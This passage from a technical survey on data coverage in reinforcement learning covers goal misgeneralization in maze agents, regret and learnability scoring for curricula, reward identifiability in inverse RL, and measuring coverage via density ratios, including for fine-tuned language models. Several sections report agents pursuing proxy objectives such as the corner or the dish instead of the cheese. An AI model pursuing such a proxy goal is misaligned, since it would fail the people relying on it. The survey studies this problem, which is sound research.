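The theorem's guarantee does not depend on α, but the practical methods' results do. As distinguishing levels became rarer, their share of the buffer fell, and every method except the strongest combination eventually produced agents that pursued the proxy. A random generator may take a long time to produce a distinguishing level for the adversary to select, and at α = 0 it never produces one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed ACCEL's edits to move the cheese freely, ACCEL avoided the failure even at α = 0. This solution requires the designer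 to include edits that can create distinguishing levels.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, studied a similar problem with skills instead of objectives. Their mazes contain a locked door and a key, but the agent needs the key only in the few mazes where the door blocks every path to the goal. Replay methods worked in small mazes but failed in larger ones, where random generation rarely produces useful levels. Mead and colleagues trained a generator that builds each maze while the agent explores it, so the generator can receive a reward for each part of the maze, not just a single score at the end.

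A distinguishing level also needs a high score once it is found. Suppose a corner-seeking mouse has never reached the cheese in some maze. Its highest return there is 0, so the estimated regret is 0, and the maze drops out of the buffer even though the true regret is close to 1. If the mouse sometimes reaches the cheese by accident, the estimate improves. In Keys and Chests, however, distinguishing levels contain so few chests that the agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse there than domain randomization because it multiplied the wrong levels.

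Other common estimates have similar weaknesses. One of them, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which the agent does better than its value function predicted. Mead and colleagues point out that hard levels usually turn out worse than predicted, so they score low. Their alternative looks for the most promising point on a trajectory. In a deterministic environment, and with a correct value function V for the current policy,

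regret ≥ max over t of [ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(t−1) r_(t−1) + γ^t V(s_t) ] − V(s₀)

because another policy could repeat the actions that led to s_t and then continue as the current policy would. If V is 0.3 at the start and 0.8 ten steps later, with no reward in between and γ = 0.99, the regret is at least 0.72 − 0.3 = 0.42. Their full method averages estimates of this kind over the trajectory. It outperformed the existing estimates in their mazes.

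The bound no longer holds if V is only a learned approximation. An overestimated V can give an unsolvable level a high score, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. For a proxy objective, this rule has the same drawback as using the highest past return, because it also removes any maze where a corner-seeking mouse has never reached the cheese.

A learned value function may also have picked up a proxy. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the network that estimates values gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. Suppose the best return in a level is 1 and the agent gets 0. If such a network predicts a return of 0.9, the regret estimated from that prediction is 0.1 instead of 1. *PACE* (2026) also argues that errors in the value function distort the usual scores, and instead scores a level by how much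 training on that level changes the policy's parameters.

Another approach scores a level by its learnability instead of regret. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses this score because earlier work found that the usual regret estimates correlate poorly with it. Learnability peaks at 0.25, when p = 0.5. If a corner-seeking mouse reaches the cheese in 2 per cent of its attempts, the level's learnability is only about 0.02, even though its regret is about 0.98. Training for learnability could therefore neglect the levels that expose a strongly established proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had tested this approach against goal misgeneralization.

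### Why the same coefficient has different effects

The bounds treat all policies that meet the training standard alike, but a learning algorithm is more likely to find some of them than others, a tendency called its inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues expected a learner to favour a proxy over the intended objective if the proxy depends on simpler features or gives more frequent rewards.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied this bias directly in Cheese on a Dish. The mouse observes a stack of grids, with one each for the walls, its own position and the cheese. In the main experiment, six identical grids showed the dish's position. With only one dish grid, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small values of α. Adding copies made domain randomization much more likely to produce a dish-seeking mouse but had little effect on the results of the regret-based methods.

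The copies contain no new information and don't change the levels, the rewards or α. The level coefficient is therefore the same in every version of the experiment, and no formula that depends only on how often levels occur could predict the different outcomes.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, examined how the bias acts during training, using a version of Cheese in the Corner without internal walls. The cheese was in a random position in 40 to 70 per cent of training levels and in the corner in the rest, so the coefficient for a deployment with random positions is only between 1.4 and 2.5. Agents first learned to move up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Many then headed straight for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way, before they finally learned to go directly to the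 cheese. Each phase was long and ended abruptly, so even with a coefficient this low, a designer who stopped training too early could deploy an agent that was still heading for the corner.

Their explanation is that learning trades regret against complexity. They measure a policy's complexity λ by the shape of the regret function around the network's parameters; it is low if many nearby parameter settings do almost equally well. In a typical setting, average complexity rose from 28 in the first phase to 126 in the second and 329 in the third. For an idealised Bayesian learner, they derive the number of trajectories n at which the preference switches from a simple policy to a more complex one with less regret:

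n / log n = (difference in λ) / (difference in regret)

With a complexity difference of 203, the switch happens at about 20,000 trajectories if the regret difference is 0.1 and at about 250,000 if it is 0.01.

This formula connects the learner's bias to the level coefficient. The extra training regret of a corner-seeking policy is α times its loss on the distinguishing levels. Halving α doubles the coefficient. If the complexities don't change, it also delays the switch by as much as doubling the complexity difference would. A coefficient that is harmless when the intended policy is about as simple as the proxy can therefore be harmful when the intended policy is much more complex. Elliott and colleagues' experiments match the predicted pattern of falling regret and rising complexity, but the exact relationship between the idealised learner and ordinary training is still unknown.

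### Which proxy does the agent learn?

When training cannot distinguish between several objectives, the coefficient does not indicate which one the agent will adopt. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. One agent can also contain two proxies. In CoinRun, the value network gave the highest values to positions at the wall where the coin usually was, but when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it and continued right every time it got there.

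Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict such outcomes. They trained 298 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, some of them on two different objects in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which one it reached first. The choices were consistent enough that, by giving each object a single score based on some of an agent's choices, they could correctly predict the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

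Shape usually influenced agents more than colour did, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem, but this depended on the object. An agent trained on a red cross mostly preferred other crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly preferred other red objects. Neither agent's training levels separated colour from shape. If we describe objects by these features, the coefficient is infinite for both a cross of another colour and a red object of another shape, so it cannot explain why one agent followed shape and the other colour.

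Brown and Young's model does so with a matrix M that measures how strongly each feature affects learning and how much the agent confuses one feature with another. Let φ be a list of yes-or-no features for the object used in training, and φ' the same for another object. If the agent starts without preferences and training runs to convergence, the model predicts

value of φ' / value of φ = (φ'ᵀ M φ) / (φᵀ M φ)

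With the fitted matrix M, training on a red cross gives a blue cross 63 per cent of the red cross's value and a red ring only 25 per cent. Training on a red diamond gives a blue diamond 42 per cent of the red diamond's value and a red ring 47 per cent, so colour has slightly more influence in this case. The linear coverage coefficients also combine features through a matrix, but theirs is the inverse of Σ_D, which depends only on the data. M describes the learner, and Brown and Young had to estimate it from the behaviour of many trained agents.

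Agents also kept valuing features of the first object after training on a second, even features the second lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Agents that had trained on more distinct features went on to pursue a wider range of objects, so in this case diversity did not narrow what they pursued to one intended objective.

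Brown and Young compared versions of their model by the average divergence between predicted and observed choices on held-out training sequences. Lower scores are better, and uniform guessing scores 0.368. The full model scored 0.153, a version that used both training stages but ignored their order scored 0.155, and a version that used only the last stage scored 0.207. The experiments used small mazes, a single network architecture, and one run per training sequence. The results suggest that a coefficient for an agent trained in several stages should include the levels from all of them, because the last stage alone leaves out objectives that the agent may still pursue.

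## What kind of coverage is needed when the objective is inferred from demonstrations or preferences?

The regret bound for proxy objectives depends on ε, the average difference between the intended objective R and the proxy R' on the training data. Training can keep ε small only if it uses some information about R. Designers often cannot write R down, so they demonstrate the behaviour they want or say which of two attempts they prefer, and the learner must infer R. Inferring it from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. This is appealing because a reward function, unlike a copied policy, can in principle guide behaviour in environments where the expert never acted.

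### Many rewards explain the same expert

Suppose the expert acts optimally from every state and the learner knows both the expert's policy and the environment perfectly. A reward function explains the expert if, for some function V of the state and some function A that is never negative,

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[ V(s') | s, a ] − A(s, a) × [1 if the expert never takes a in s, otherwise 0]

Here V gives the optimal values, and A measures how much worse the unused actions are. Both can be chosen freely. If both are zero, the reward is zero everywhere and every policy is optimal.

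Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, show how to estimate this whole family of rewards from offline data. They use pessimism and assume that the data cover the policies used to compare rewards. To transfer a reward to a new environment, they also need a bound on how much more often policies there visit each state and action than the data do. These conditions make each estimated reward close to the true one with the same V and A, but they do not determine which V and A are the expert's.

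Gaps in the data add to the ambiguity. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) therefore distinguishes rewards that make the expert optimal in every environment consistent with the data from rewards that do so in at least one. Suppose a mouse always goes left to a small piece of cheese, and the data don't show where the path on the right leads. A reward that is higher for large pieces than for small ones belongs only to the second set, because going left would be a mistake if a large piece lay on the right. Better coverage reduces the difference between the two sets, but V and A remain free.

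An expert who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more. The usual model is entropy regularisation, in which the expert gets a bonus for randomness and therefore takes better actions more often without always taking the best one. The frequencies then show how much better one action is than another, which leaves

R(s, a) = (1/η) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[ V(s') | s, a ]

where a larger η means a more consistent expert. A has disappeared, but V is still free. With 20 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 100 numbers, and 20 degrees of freedom remain however many demonstrations the learner sees.

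This freedom is harmless in the original environment, where it amounts to the additions h(s) − γh(s') described earlier. It can do harm once the transitions change from P to P'. If we remove the part that is harmless under P', the remaining error in the reward is

γ × ( E_{P'}[ h(s') | s, a ] − E_P[ h(s') | s, a ] )

which can favour the wrong action.

### Full coverage can leave an objective and its opposite

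An example in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how bad this can be. It has two states, two actions and γ = 0.9, and the true reward R is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the next state is state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does, so the expert has no reason to prefer either action and picks each half the time. An expert with the reward −R would do the same.

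No policy in this environment visits any state-action pair more than twice as often as the expert does, so the all-policy coefficient is 2, which is excellent by the usual measure. Even so, the difference between R and −R cannot be detected from the demonstrations, although it averages 0.55 over the data.

Suppose a designer infers −R and uses it in a new environment where state 1 is permanent. From state 0, one action stays and the other moves to state 1. An agent trained on −R stays in state 0 with a probability of about 96 per cent at each step, while the expert would leave with a probability of about 79 per cent. The agent loses about 4.8 on average, where the reward alone can total at most 10. (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour print this transition law with state 1 in place of state 0, but their figure of 4.81 fits the version given here.)

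A second training environment can resolve the ambiguity. In one such environment, the next state is state 0 with probability 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises this probability by β. An expert who values state 1 tends to avoid that action. With β = 0.75, the expert avoids it 71 per cent of the time under R and 23 per cent under −R, so a dozen visits to state 0 are usually enough to distinguish the two rewards. With β = 0.01, the figures are 50.2 and 49.8 per cent, and distinguishing the rewards takes more than 100,000 visits.

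Transfer to arbitrary environments requires identifying the reward up to a constant, and earlier work gave a yes-or-no test for whether two environments are enough to do this. With S states, the matrix [E − γP₀, E − γP₁] must have rank 2S − 1, where E repeats a function of the state for every action. This example passes the test for every β above zero. The test assumes that the learner knows the expert's policy exactly, so it gives the same result for a dozen visits as for 100,000.

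Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with an angle. If we ignore constants, the rewards that explain the expert in each environment of the example form a line, and imperfect data widen the line into a band. Two bands that cross at a wide angle overlap in a small region around the true reward, while two nearly parallel bands overlap in a long one that may contain very different rewards. Suppose that both experts are within ε₀ of optimal under the inferred reward. The loss in any environment with the same states and actions is then at most

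ε₀ / ( c × sin²(θ/2) )

where c depends on the problem and θ is the second principal angle between the two sets of harmless additions. (The first is always zero, because adding a constant is harmless everywhere.) In the example, θ is about 36 degrees for β = 0.75 and 0.4 degrees for β = 0.01, which makes the factor 1/sin²(θ/2) about 9,000 times larger.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this in a grid world with two experts, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. Stronger winds made the angle larger, and the inferred rewards then worked better in a south wind. The guarantee can be very loose. With rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and an entropy bonus of weight 1, one factor in 1/c is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. The guarantee gets looser as the expert becomes more consistent. They also show that a reward inferred from a single expert transfers to environments whose transitions differ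 only slightly.

### Comparing what training reveals with what deployment needs

A designer who can choose where the expert gives demonstrations needs to know which environments would be most informative. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. For each environment P they define an information matrix

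I_P = η E[ A Aᵀ ]

where the vector A now records how much the expert's choices along a trajectory changed the expected total of each feature. If uᵀ I_P u = 0, changing the weights in direction u doesn't affect the expert's behaviour in P, so demonstrations there reveal nothing about that direction.

After k rounds of demonstrations in environments P₁, …, P_k, they compare this information with what an environment P needs:

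g_k(P) = max over u of (uᵀ I_P u) / (uᵀ (I_{P₁} + … + I_{P_k}) u)

The maximum runs over the directions about which the demonstrations carry some information. With enough demonstrations in every identifiable direction, a policy trained on the inferred reward has regret in P of at most g_k(P) times a factor that grows logarithmically with k.

Like the relative condition number for linear features, this is the ratio of what the target requires to what the data provide, taken in the worst direction. But Σ_D measures how often features occur, while I_P measures how strongly they influence the expert's choices. In the two-state example, the expert visits every state and action, but I_P is zero in the first environment because the choices have no consequences. g_k adds up information instead of averaging it, so we have to multiply it by k to get a coefficient that doesn't depend on the amount of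 data.

For example, suppose a mouse chooses once between two squares, and its reward is θ₁ if the square contains cheese plus θ₂ if the square is in the corner. Let η = 1.

| Maze | Left | Right | Goes left if (θ₁, θ₂) = (1, 0) | Goes left if (θ₁, θ₂) = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cheese in the corner | empty square elsewhere | 73% | 73% |
| B | cheese elsewhere | empty corner | 73% | 27% |
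| C | cheese elsewhere | empty square elsewhere | 73% | 50% |

Demonstrations in maze A give information only about θ₁ + θ₂. Their information matrix is 0.197 × xxᵀ with x = (1, 1), which gives zero in the direction (1, −1). Maze B has x = (1, −1), so its demonstrations provide the missing information about θ₁ − θ₂.

Suppose the expert seeks cheese and gives a fraction α of its k demonstrations in maze B and the rest in maze A. Then g_k(B) = 1/(αk), so k·g_k(B) = 1/α, which is also the level coefficient for a deployment that consists only of maze B. If one in 100 demonstrations comes from maze B, both quantities are 100.

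The two measures differ for maze C. If half the demonstrations come from A and half from B, k × g_k(C) is 1, the same as if they had all come from C, but the level coefficient is infinite because C never occurs in training. Two mazes are enough here because the reward has only two unknown weights.

If all the demonstrations come from maze A, the direction (1, −1) is missing. For this case, Villin and colleagues prove a bound with two terms on the regret in a new environment. The first term shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second is proportional to the information required in the missing directions for the new environment, times the square of the largest possible weight vector, and more demonstrations in the same environments cannot reduce it. A coverage coefficient can be infinite when a direction is missing, but this second term is finite, only because the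 weights are bounded.

The method first uses each environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one with the largest estimated g_k. The resulting bound depends on the number of identifiable reward directions rather than the number of environments. If one environment is informative and a hundred others are redundant, continuing to cycle through them all would use most of the expert's time on the redundant ones.

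The test used randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner had 10 training environments and 100 demonstrations, and the table shows 100 times the worst regret over 1,000 new environments. In the "evenly diverse" sets, all pairs of training environments differ by similar amounts.

| Method | Evenly diverse | Unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Choose by g_k from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
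| Take turns | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Infer a reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copy the expert in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With only one environment, the inferred reward transferred worse than a copy of the expert's policy, so inferring the objective helped only when the demonstrations came from environments with different dynamics. Choosing environments carefully mattered little when they were all about equally distinct, but much more when some were redundant.

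In a second test, with 100 random mazes, choosing by g_k from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. This method often picked mazes in which the mouse could not reach any of the goals. An expert that wanders at random in such a maze shows that no reachable square is better than another, which helps to rule out objectives. An agent that trains on reward learns nothing from these mazes.

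These results do not need a condition from earlier work, which required either that every state stay reachable in the expert's environment or that the demonstrations cover the states visited in the new environment. But they assume the designer has listed the right features. If the mouse's feature list omits the corner, demonstrations in maze A appear to identify the reward completely.

### Reward labels and comparisons

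Labels that give the reward directly remove the ambiguity about V, but they can still miss a feature direction. In maze A, every label is either θ₁ + θ₂ or 0, so labelling the whole dataset would not separate the reward for cheese from the reward for the corner. This is an example of the limit mentioned earlier from *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, that no choice of labels can make up for a feature direction missing from the data.

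When the data cover those directions, the paper's regret bound has two parts, one fixed by the recorded transitions and one that depends on the labels. If the learner chooses labels greedily to reduce uncertainty over a fixed reference distribution, the second part shrinks roughly like √(κr/B), where B is the number of labels and κr is the relative condition number times the number of feature directions. Collecting four times as many labels therefore halves the second part but doesn't change the first.

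Within those limits, it matters a great deal which states are labelled. The paper's practical method favours states that have uncertain reward estimates and from which the agent can reach states that look valuable. In a large simulated maze, it reached 95 per cent of the return available with full labels after labelling 0.15 per cent of the states, while random selection had to label 2.88 per cent.

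Preferences provide differences between rewards instead of their absolute values. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, ask when differences are better even if numerical scores are available. In their setting, each prompt has several scored responses, and the average score for response a to prompt x is f(x, a) + b(x). The term b(x) depends only on the prompt, as when raters score all answers to easy questions generously, so it doesn't affect which response is best.

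A pointwise learner fits the scores directly, and a pairwise learner fits the differences between scores for the same prompt, where b(x) cancels. For a finite class of functions that contains f, Lee and colleagues bound the squared error in the predicted differences. Only the pointwise bound includes a term for the part of b(x) that the class cannot represent, and this term does not shrink with more data. Another term depends on the range of the scores. With pairing, it falls with the total number of responses instead of the number of prompts, which improves the rate by a factor of four when each prompt has four responses. However, the pairwise bound has larger constants, which can cancel this gain.

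For linear functions, neither method is always better. Suppose the only feature is response length, which varies 10 times as much between prompts as within them. If b(x) is zero, the pointwise learner can use the large differences between prompts, while the pairwise learner can use only the small differences within them. With four responses per prompt, the pairwise learner's squared error is then more than 100 times larger. But if prompts that need long answers also get higher scores for some other reason, the pointwise learner wrongly attributes the higher scores to length, and more data of the same kind do not correct the error.

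Comparison data need to cover the differences in features between paired responses. A dataset can contain every kind of response and still leave a direction uncovered if the two responses in each pair never differ along it. In maze A, comparing the two squares again gives information only about θ₁ + θ₂, while one reliable comparison in maze B shows whether the cheese or the corner matters more.

Comparisons for the same prompt also leave b(x) unknown. This doesn't matter if each prompt is a separate one-step problem. In a longer task, the agent's actions influence which states come next, so a reward that depends only on the state can change the best policy. Comparing the immediate rewards of actions in the same state would not reveal that reward.

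### When an exploratory expert helps

A learner that only needs to match the expert's return can try to avoid inferring the objective. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) studies learners whose function class contains the expert's value function but may be unable to represent the expert's policy. It shows that demonstrations alone can be nearly useless for such learners, because a good expert avoids the states where they need help.

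In their construction, one action leads to a safe state with a guaranteed reward of 1, and the other leads to a risky state where one of two further actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. Two candidate value functions disagree about which of these further actions gives the reward. Both assign a value of 1 to each first action, because an optimal expert would choose correctly in the risky state. The expert always takes the safe route, so the risky state never appears in the data. A learner that chooses by value alone takes the risky route half the time and then chooses wrongly half the time. Its average reward is therefore 1/4 lower than the expert's, even with unlimited demonstrations.

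A learner could solve this version by copying the expert's first action, so Viano and colleagues use many copies of the starting state and vary which action is safe. A demonstration in one copy then doesn't help in another. Any offline learner needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of copies, even though the class still contains only two value functions. By their proof, a learner needs more than 3,000 demonstrations when there are 1,000 copies and the permitted loss is 0.01.

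This lower bound no longer applies if the expert is optimal and its demonstrations cover the states that the learner's policy visits. An existing offline algorithm then succeeds, and its function class only has to contain the expert's value function. The density ratio that measures this coverage has the learner's visits in the numerator, like the coefficient C_π' in the regret bound for proxies. In the lower-bound construction, an expert that sometimes took the risky route would lose nothing and would show the learner what to do there.

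Viano and colleagues do not think this condition is easy to satisfy in practice. An optimal expert explores only when several actions are equally good, or when chance or a varied starting point leads it to unusual states. For example, a skilled mouse that starts every demonstration at the maze entrance never shows how to recover from a wrong turn.

The alternative is to let the learner act and ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches. Viano and colleagues give an algorithm that does this, and the number of questions it needs depends on the size of the value function class, not the number of states. In the construction with many copies, one question in a risky state is enough. But knowing the reward function does not replace knowing the value function. They prove that a learner that knows the reward exactly and can question the expert as it acts may still need a number of episodes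 proportional to the number of states, because it cannot tell from the reward which actions lead to rewarding states.

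## Can anyone compute the coefficient?

In a bandit, anyone can compute a policy's coefficient by counting how often each arm appears in the data. With a sequence of decisions, the coefficient also depends on transition probabilities that the learner does not know, so the learner generally cannot compute it, as Jiang and Xie point out.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients received a drug at their first visit, and 5 of those 10 were in a critical condition at the second. The true probability of a critical condition after the drug could be anywhere from about 24 to 76 per cent. For a policy that always prescribes the drug, the density ratio for critical patients is uncertain by the same factor of three, and later visits add to the uncertainty. The estimate is least reliable where data are scarce, which is also where the ratio tends to be large.

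The maximum is also hard to estimate, even if the dynamics are known. If a state and action never appear together in 10,000 records, their probability under the data distribution could still be as high as about 0.0003. For a policy that spends 1 per cent of its time there, the density ratio is at least about 33 and may be infinite. In general, no finite dataset is enough to determine whether the ratio is finite.

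Computing C* also requires the optimal policy, which the learner is trying to find. For unintended objectives, computing the regret bound requires the coefficient of the policy that each proxy would produce. A designer with a simulator can train an agent on every proxy they can think of and record where it goes, but this leaves out the proxies that nobody thought of. Computing the level coefficient requires the probability of each level in deployment. The researchers knew this in the maze experiments because they had written both generators, but designers rarely know it for a real deployment.

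Miyaguchi (2024), in *Worst-Case Offline Reinforcement Learning with Arbitrary Data Support*, argues that the assumption of a finite coefficient is easy to violate and hard to verify. Records may be censored, the starting states may change, or the people who made the recorded decisions may have followed unwritten rules. Miyaguchi instead scores each policy by its return in the worst environment consistent with the data distribution. This is equivalent to ending the episode, with no further reward, as soon as the policy takes an action outside the data. The score is well defined even when the coefficient is infinite, and it equals the ordinary return for policies that stay within the data. A learner can use the score without knowing the coefficient, but it doesn't measure how diverse the data are.

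### Learning the density ratio

A more direct approach is to estimate the density ratio. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) describes how to do this with a classifier. The method fits a model of the environment to the data, simulates the candidate policy in it, and trains a classifier to tell simulated state-action pairs from recorded ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a pair a probability p of being simulated, the estimated density ratio is p/(1 − p).

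This replaces the unknown optimal policy with a candidate the designer already has, which is enough to decide whether to deploy that candidate. But the simulation is accurate only where the data support the model. Large ratios are also very sensitive to small errors in the classifier. A probability of 0.99 gives a ratio of 99, while 0.999 gives 999.

Jiang and Xie describe methods that need no simulation. They use the balance condition that any occupancy must satisfy. If w is the true density ratio, then for every function f,

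(1 − γ) E[ f(s₀, a₀) ] + E_D[ w(s, a) × (γ f(s', a') − f(s, a)) ] = 0

where a₀ and a' are the actions that the policy takes in the starting state and the next state. The algorithm chooses w to make the largest violation as small as possible over a class of test functions, known as discriminators. With neural networks this two-sided optimisation is difficult, which is one reason why practitioners rarely use it.

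The result also depends on the discriminators. In the earlier example of a doctor choosing a dose, the records contain only x = −1 and x = +1, and the policy always gives x = 0. If the discriminators are straight lines, w = 1 for every record satisfies the condition exactly, because the average of any line over the records equals its value at 0. The learned ratio then indicates perfect coverage even though the true ratio is infinite. The learned weights are therefore misleading as a measure of whether the data contain what the policy visits, but they are still useful for estimating the policy's return if the response is a straight line. Jiang and Xie show that weights of this kind can have a second moment equal to C_avg, the coefficient that counts only errors the function class can produce.

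### Effective sample size and leverage

Estimated ratios still have to be summarised. The effective sample size is

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

where the sums run over the n records. If the weights are accurate and n is large, it is close to n/E_D[w²], the number of records divided by the second moment of the density ratio. The guarantee for estimating a policy's return depends on the same quantity, so this is a sensible target. An effective sample size of 500 from 10,000 records corresponds to a second moment of 20.

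However, the formula uses only the records that exist. Suppose a policy divides its time equally between situations A and B, and only one record in a million comes from B. The second moment of the weights is about 250,000. A dataset of 10,000 records has a 99 per cent chance of containing nothing from B. Every record then has a weight of 0.5 and the effective sample size is 10,000, the best possible value. The average weight is a clue that something is missing, because it is 0.5 when it should be 1. But doubling every weight doesn't change the effective sample size, so it can't be used to detect that B is missing.

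Leverage scores measure coverage in feature space. If X is the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of the records, the leverage of a feature vector φ is

φᵀ (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ φ

where λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. A high score means that few records point in that direction. If λ is negligible, n times the average leverage over a policy's visits is the expected feature norm, one of the linear coverage coefficients.

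Steier computes leverage for the recorded points instead of the points the policy visits, which can hide a gap in the data. In the mouse example, let the two features be whether the mouse is at the cheese and whether it is in the corner. Suppose all 10,000 records end with both. With λ = 1, every record has a leverage of about 0.0001, which looks excellent. But a mouse that reaches cheese away from the corner has a leverage of about 0.5. We can find this gap only by computing leverage for a maze where the cheese is away from the corner.

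Steier combines these measures into a test that a dataset must pass before anyone deploys a policy learned from it. At every step, the effective sample size must be at least 200, the 99th percentile of the weights at most 30, and the 95th percentile of the leverage scores at most 0.5. He calls these thresholds practical defaults, not theoretical cutoffs. The test also clips large weights for stability, so every dataset would meet the second requirement if the weights were clipped at 30 or below.

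In Steier's worked example, 5,000 episodes of random movement in a grid world give an effective sample size of 74 and fail the test. Adding 200 episodes near the candidate policy's path raises it to 312, and the data pass. The survey introduces no new data or code, so the example illustrates the procedure but isn't evidence that it works. Steier lists confidence intervals for such estimates as an open problem, so a pass has no known error rate.

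### Counting distinct states and actions

Most experiments use a simpler measure, the number of distinct state-action pairs in the dataset. Counting pairs requires no model of the environment and no candidate policy, but it ignores how often each pair occurs. Suppose one dataset contains 1,000 pairs with 10 records each. Another contains the same pairs, but has 9,001 records of one pair and one record of each of the other 999. Both have 10,000 records and 1,000 distinct pairs, but a policy that stays at one of those 999 pairs has a coefficient of 1,000 in the first dataset and 10,000 in the second. If observations are continuous, almost every record is distinct, so the count roughly equals the size of the dataset.

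*Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) lists the count among several candidate measures, alongside the randomness of the data-collecting policy and the spread of episode lengths. It calls measuring exploration in a dataset difficult in itself. For example, a fully random policy tries every action, but only in the states that random behaviour can reach.

Several studies have compared the count with how well agents later perform. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measured the count of distinct pairs and the quality of the recorded trajectories, and compared them with the best policy each algorithm found. Deep Q-networks (DQN) and their variants, which rely on their value estimates, needed a high count to find a good policy. Algorithms that keep the learned policy close to the recorded behaviour could do well with few distinct pairs if the trajectories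 were good.

*The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) changed the coverage instead of only measuring it. Enforcing wider coverage substantially improved DQN in every environment, even though the original data were already rich in rewards, but it did not substantially improve conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic method. This fits the theory, in which methods that use point estimates need coverage of every policy, while pessimistic methods need coverage of only one.

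In *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024), which studies very large populations of interacting agents, the count correlated strongly with performance. Trajectory quality was a weaker predictor, except for datasets from experts or from entirely random behaviour.

*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) found something similar in factory scheduling, where the count was the only dataset measure significantly correlated with performance. A second measure, meant to capture how densely the data support the states that a good policy uses, showed no such correlation. This counts somewhat against the theory, because the second measure more closely resembles a density ratio for one policy. The paper says coverage matters in scheduling because the reward at each step exactly matches the final objective and every solution takes the same number of steps. The result may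 therefore not extend to problems without those features.

A single count also combines different kinds of variety. *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) varied the number of distinct goals separately from the number of learning histories per goal. A method that imitates these histories did notably worse on one task when no goal was repeated. With enough distinct goals, offline reinforcement learning did nearly as well with one history per goal as with five.

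All these studies measured success at the intended task. None tested whether a higher count makes an agent less likely to adopt a proxy objective.

### Reading the ratio from a language model

Language models remove one obstacle. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it outputs a probability for every possible next token. If x is a prompt and y a complete answer, multiplying the token probabilities gives π(y | x), the exact probability of the answer. Let π_ref be the reference model from which fine-tuning starts. If we treat the whole answer as one action, the coefficient of a new policy π is

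C_π = max over x and y of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

The dynamics are known, because each new token is added to the text. Anyone with access to both models can compute the ratio exactly for any given answer.

The ratio for an answer is the product of its token ratios, so small changes compound. The table shows the result when every token's probability rises by the same factor:

| Ratio per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
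|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 1.01 | 2.7 | 21,000 |
| 1.05 | 130 | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| 1.1 | 14,000 | 2.5 × 10⁴¹ |

This is the same exponential growth that makes importance sampling fail over long horizons. Measuring coverage of states instead of trajectories does not help here, because the state is the entire text so far and each distinct text is a separate state. Most tokens are nearly certain given what came before, and their ratios stay close to 1. But if 20 tokens in an answer each become twice as likely, the ratio for the whole answer is about a million.

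The coefficient is a maximum over more answers than anyone could check, and sampling from the new model gives only a lower bound on it. Suppose the new model gives one answer with probability 1 in 1,000, and the reference model gives it with probability 1 in a trillion. The coefficient is then at least a billion, but 100 samples from the new model have about a 90 per cent chance of missing that answer.

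The KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio, is much easier to estimate, and developers often penalise it during fine-tuning. But it can stay small when the ratio is enormous. If a model outputs a particular text 1 per cent of the time, and the reference model gives that text a probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰, the ratio for that text is about 10²¹⁵, but the text adds only about 5 to the KL divergence. Jiang and Xie call the logarithm a very weak regulariser because it permits exponentially large ratios.

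### Does pre-training provide coverage?

Before fine-tuning, developers pre-train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study whether this gives good answers enough probability for later training to find them. They replace the maximum ratio with a coverage profile:

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = the probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N

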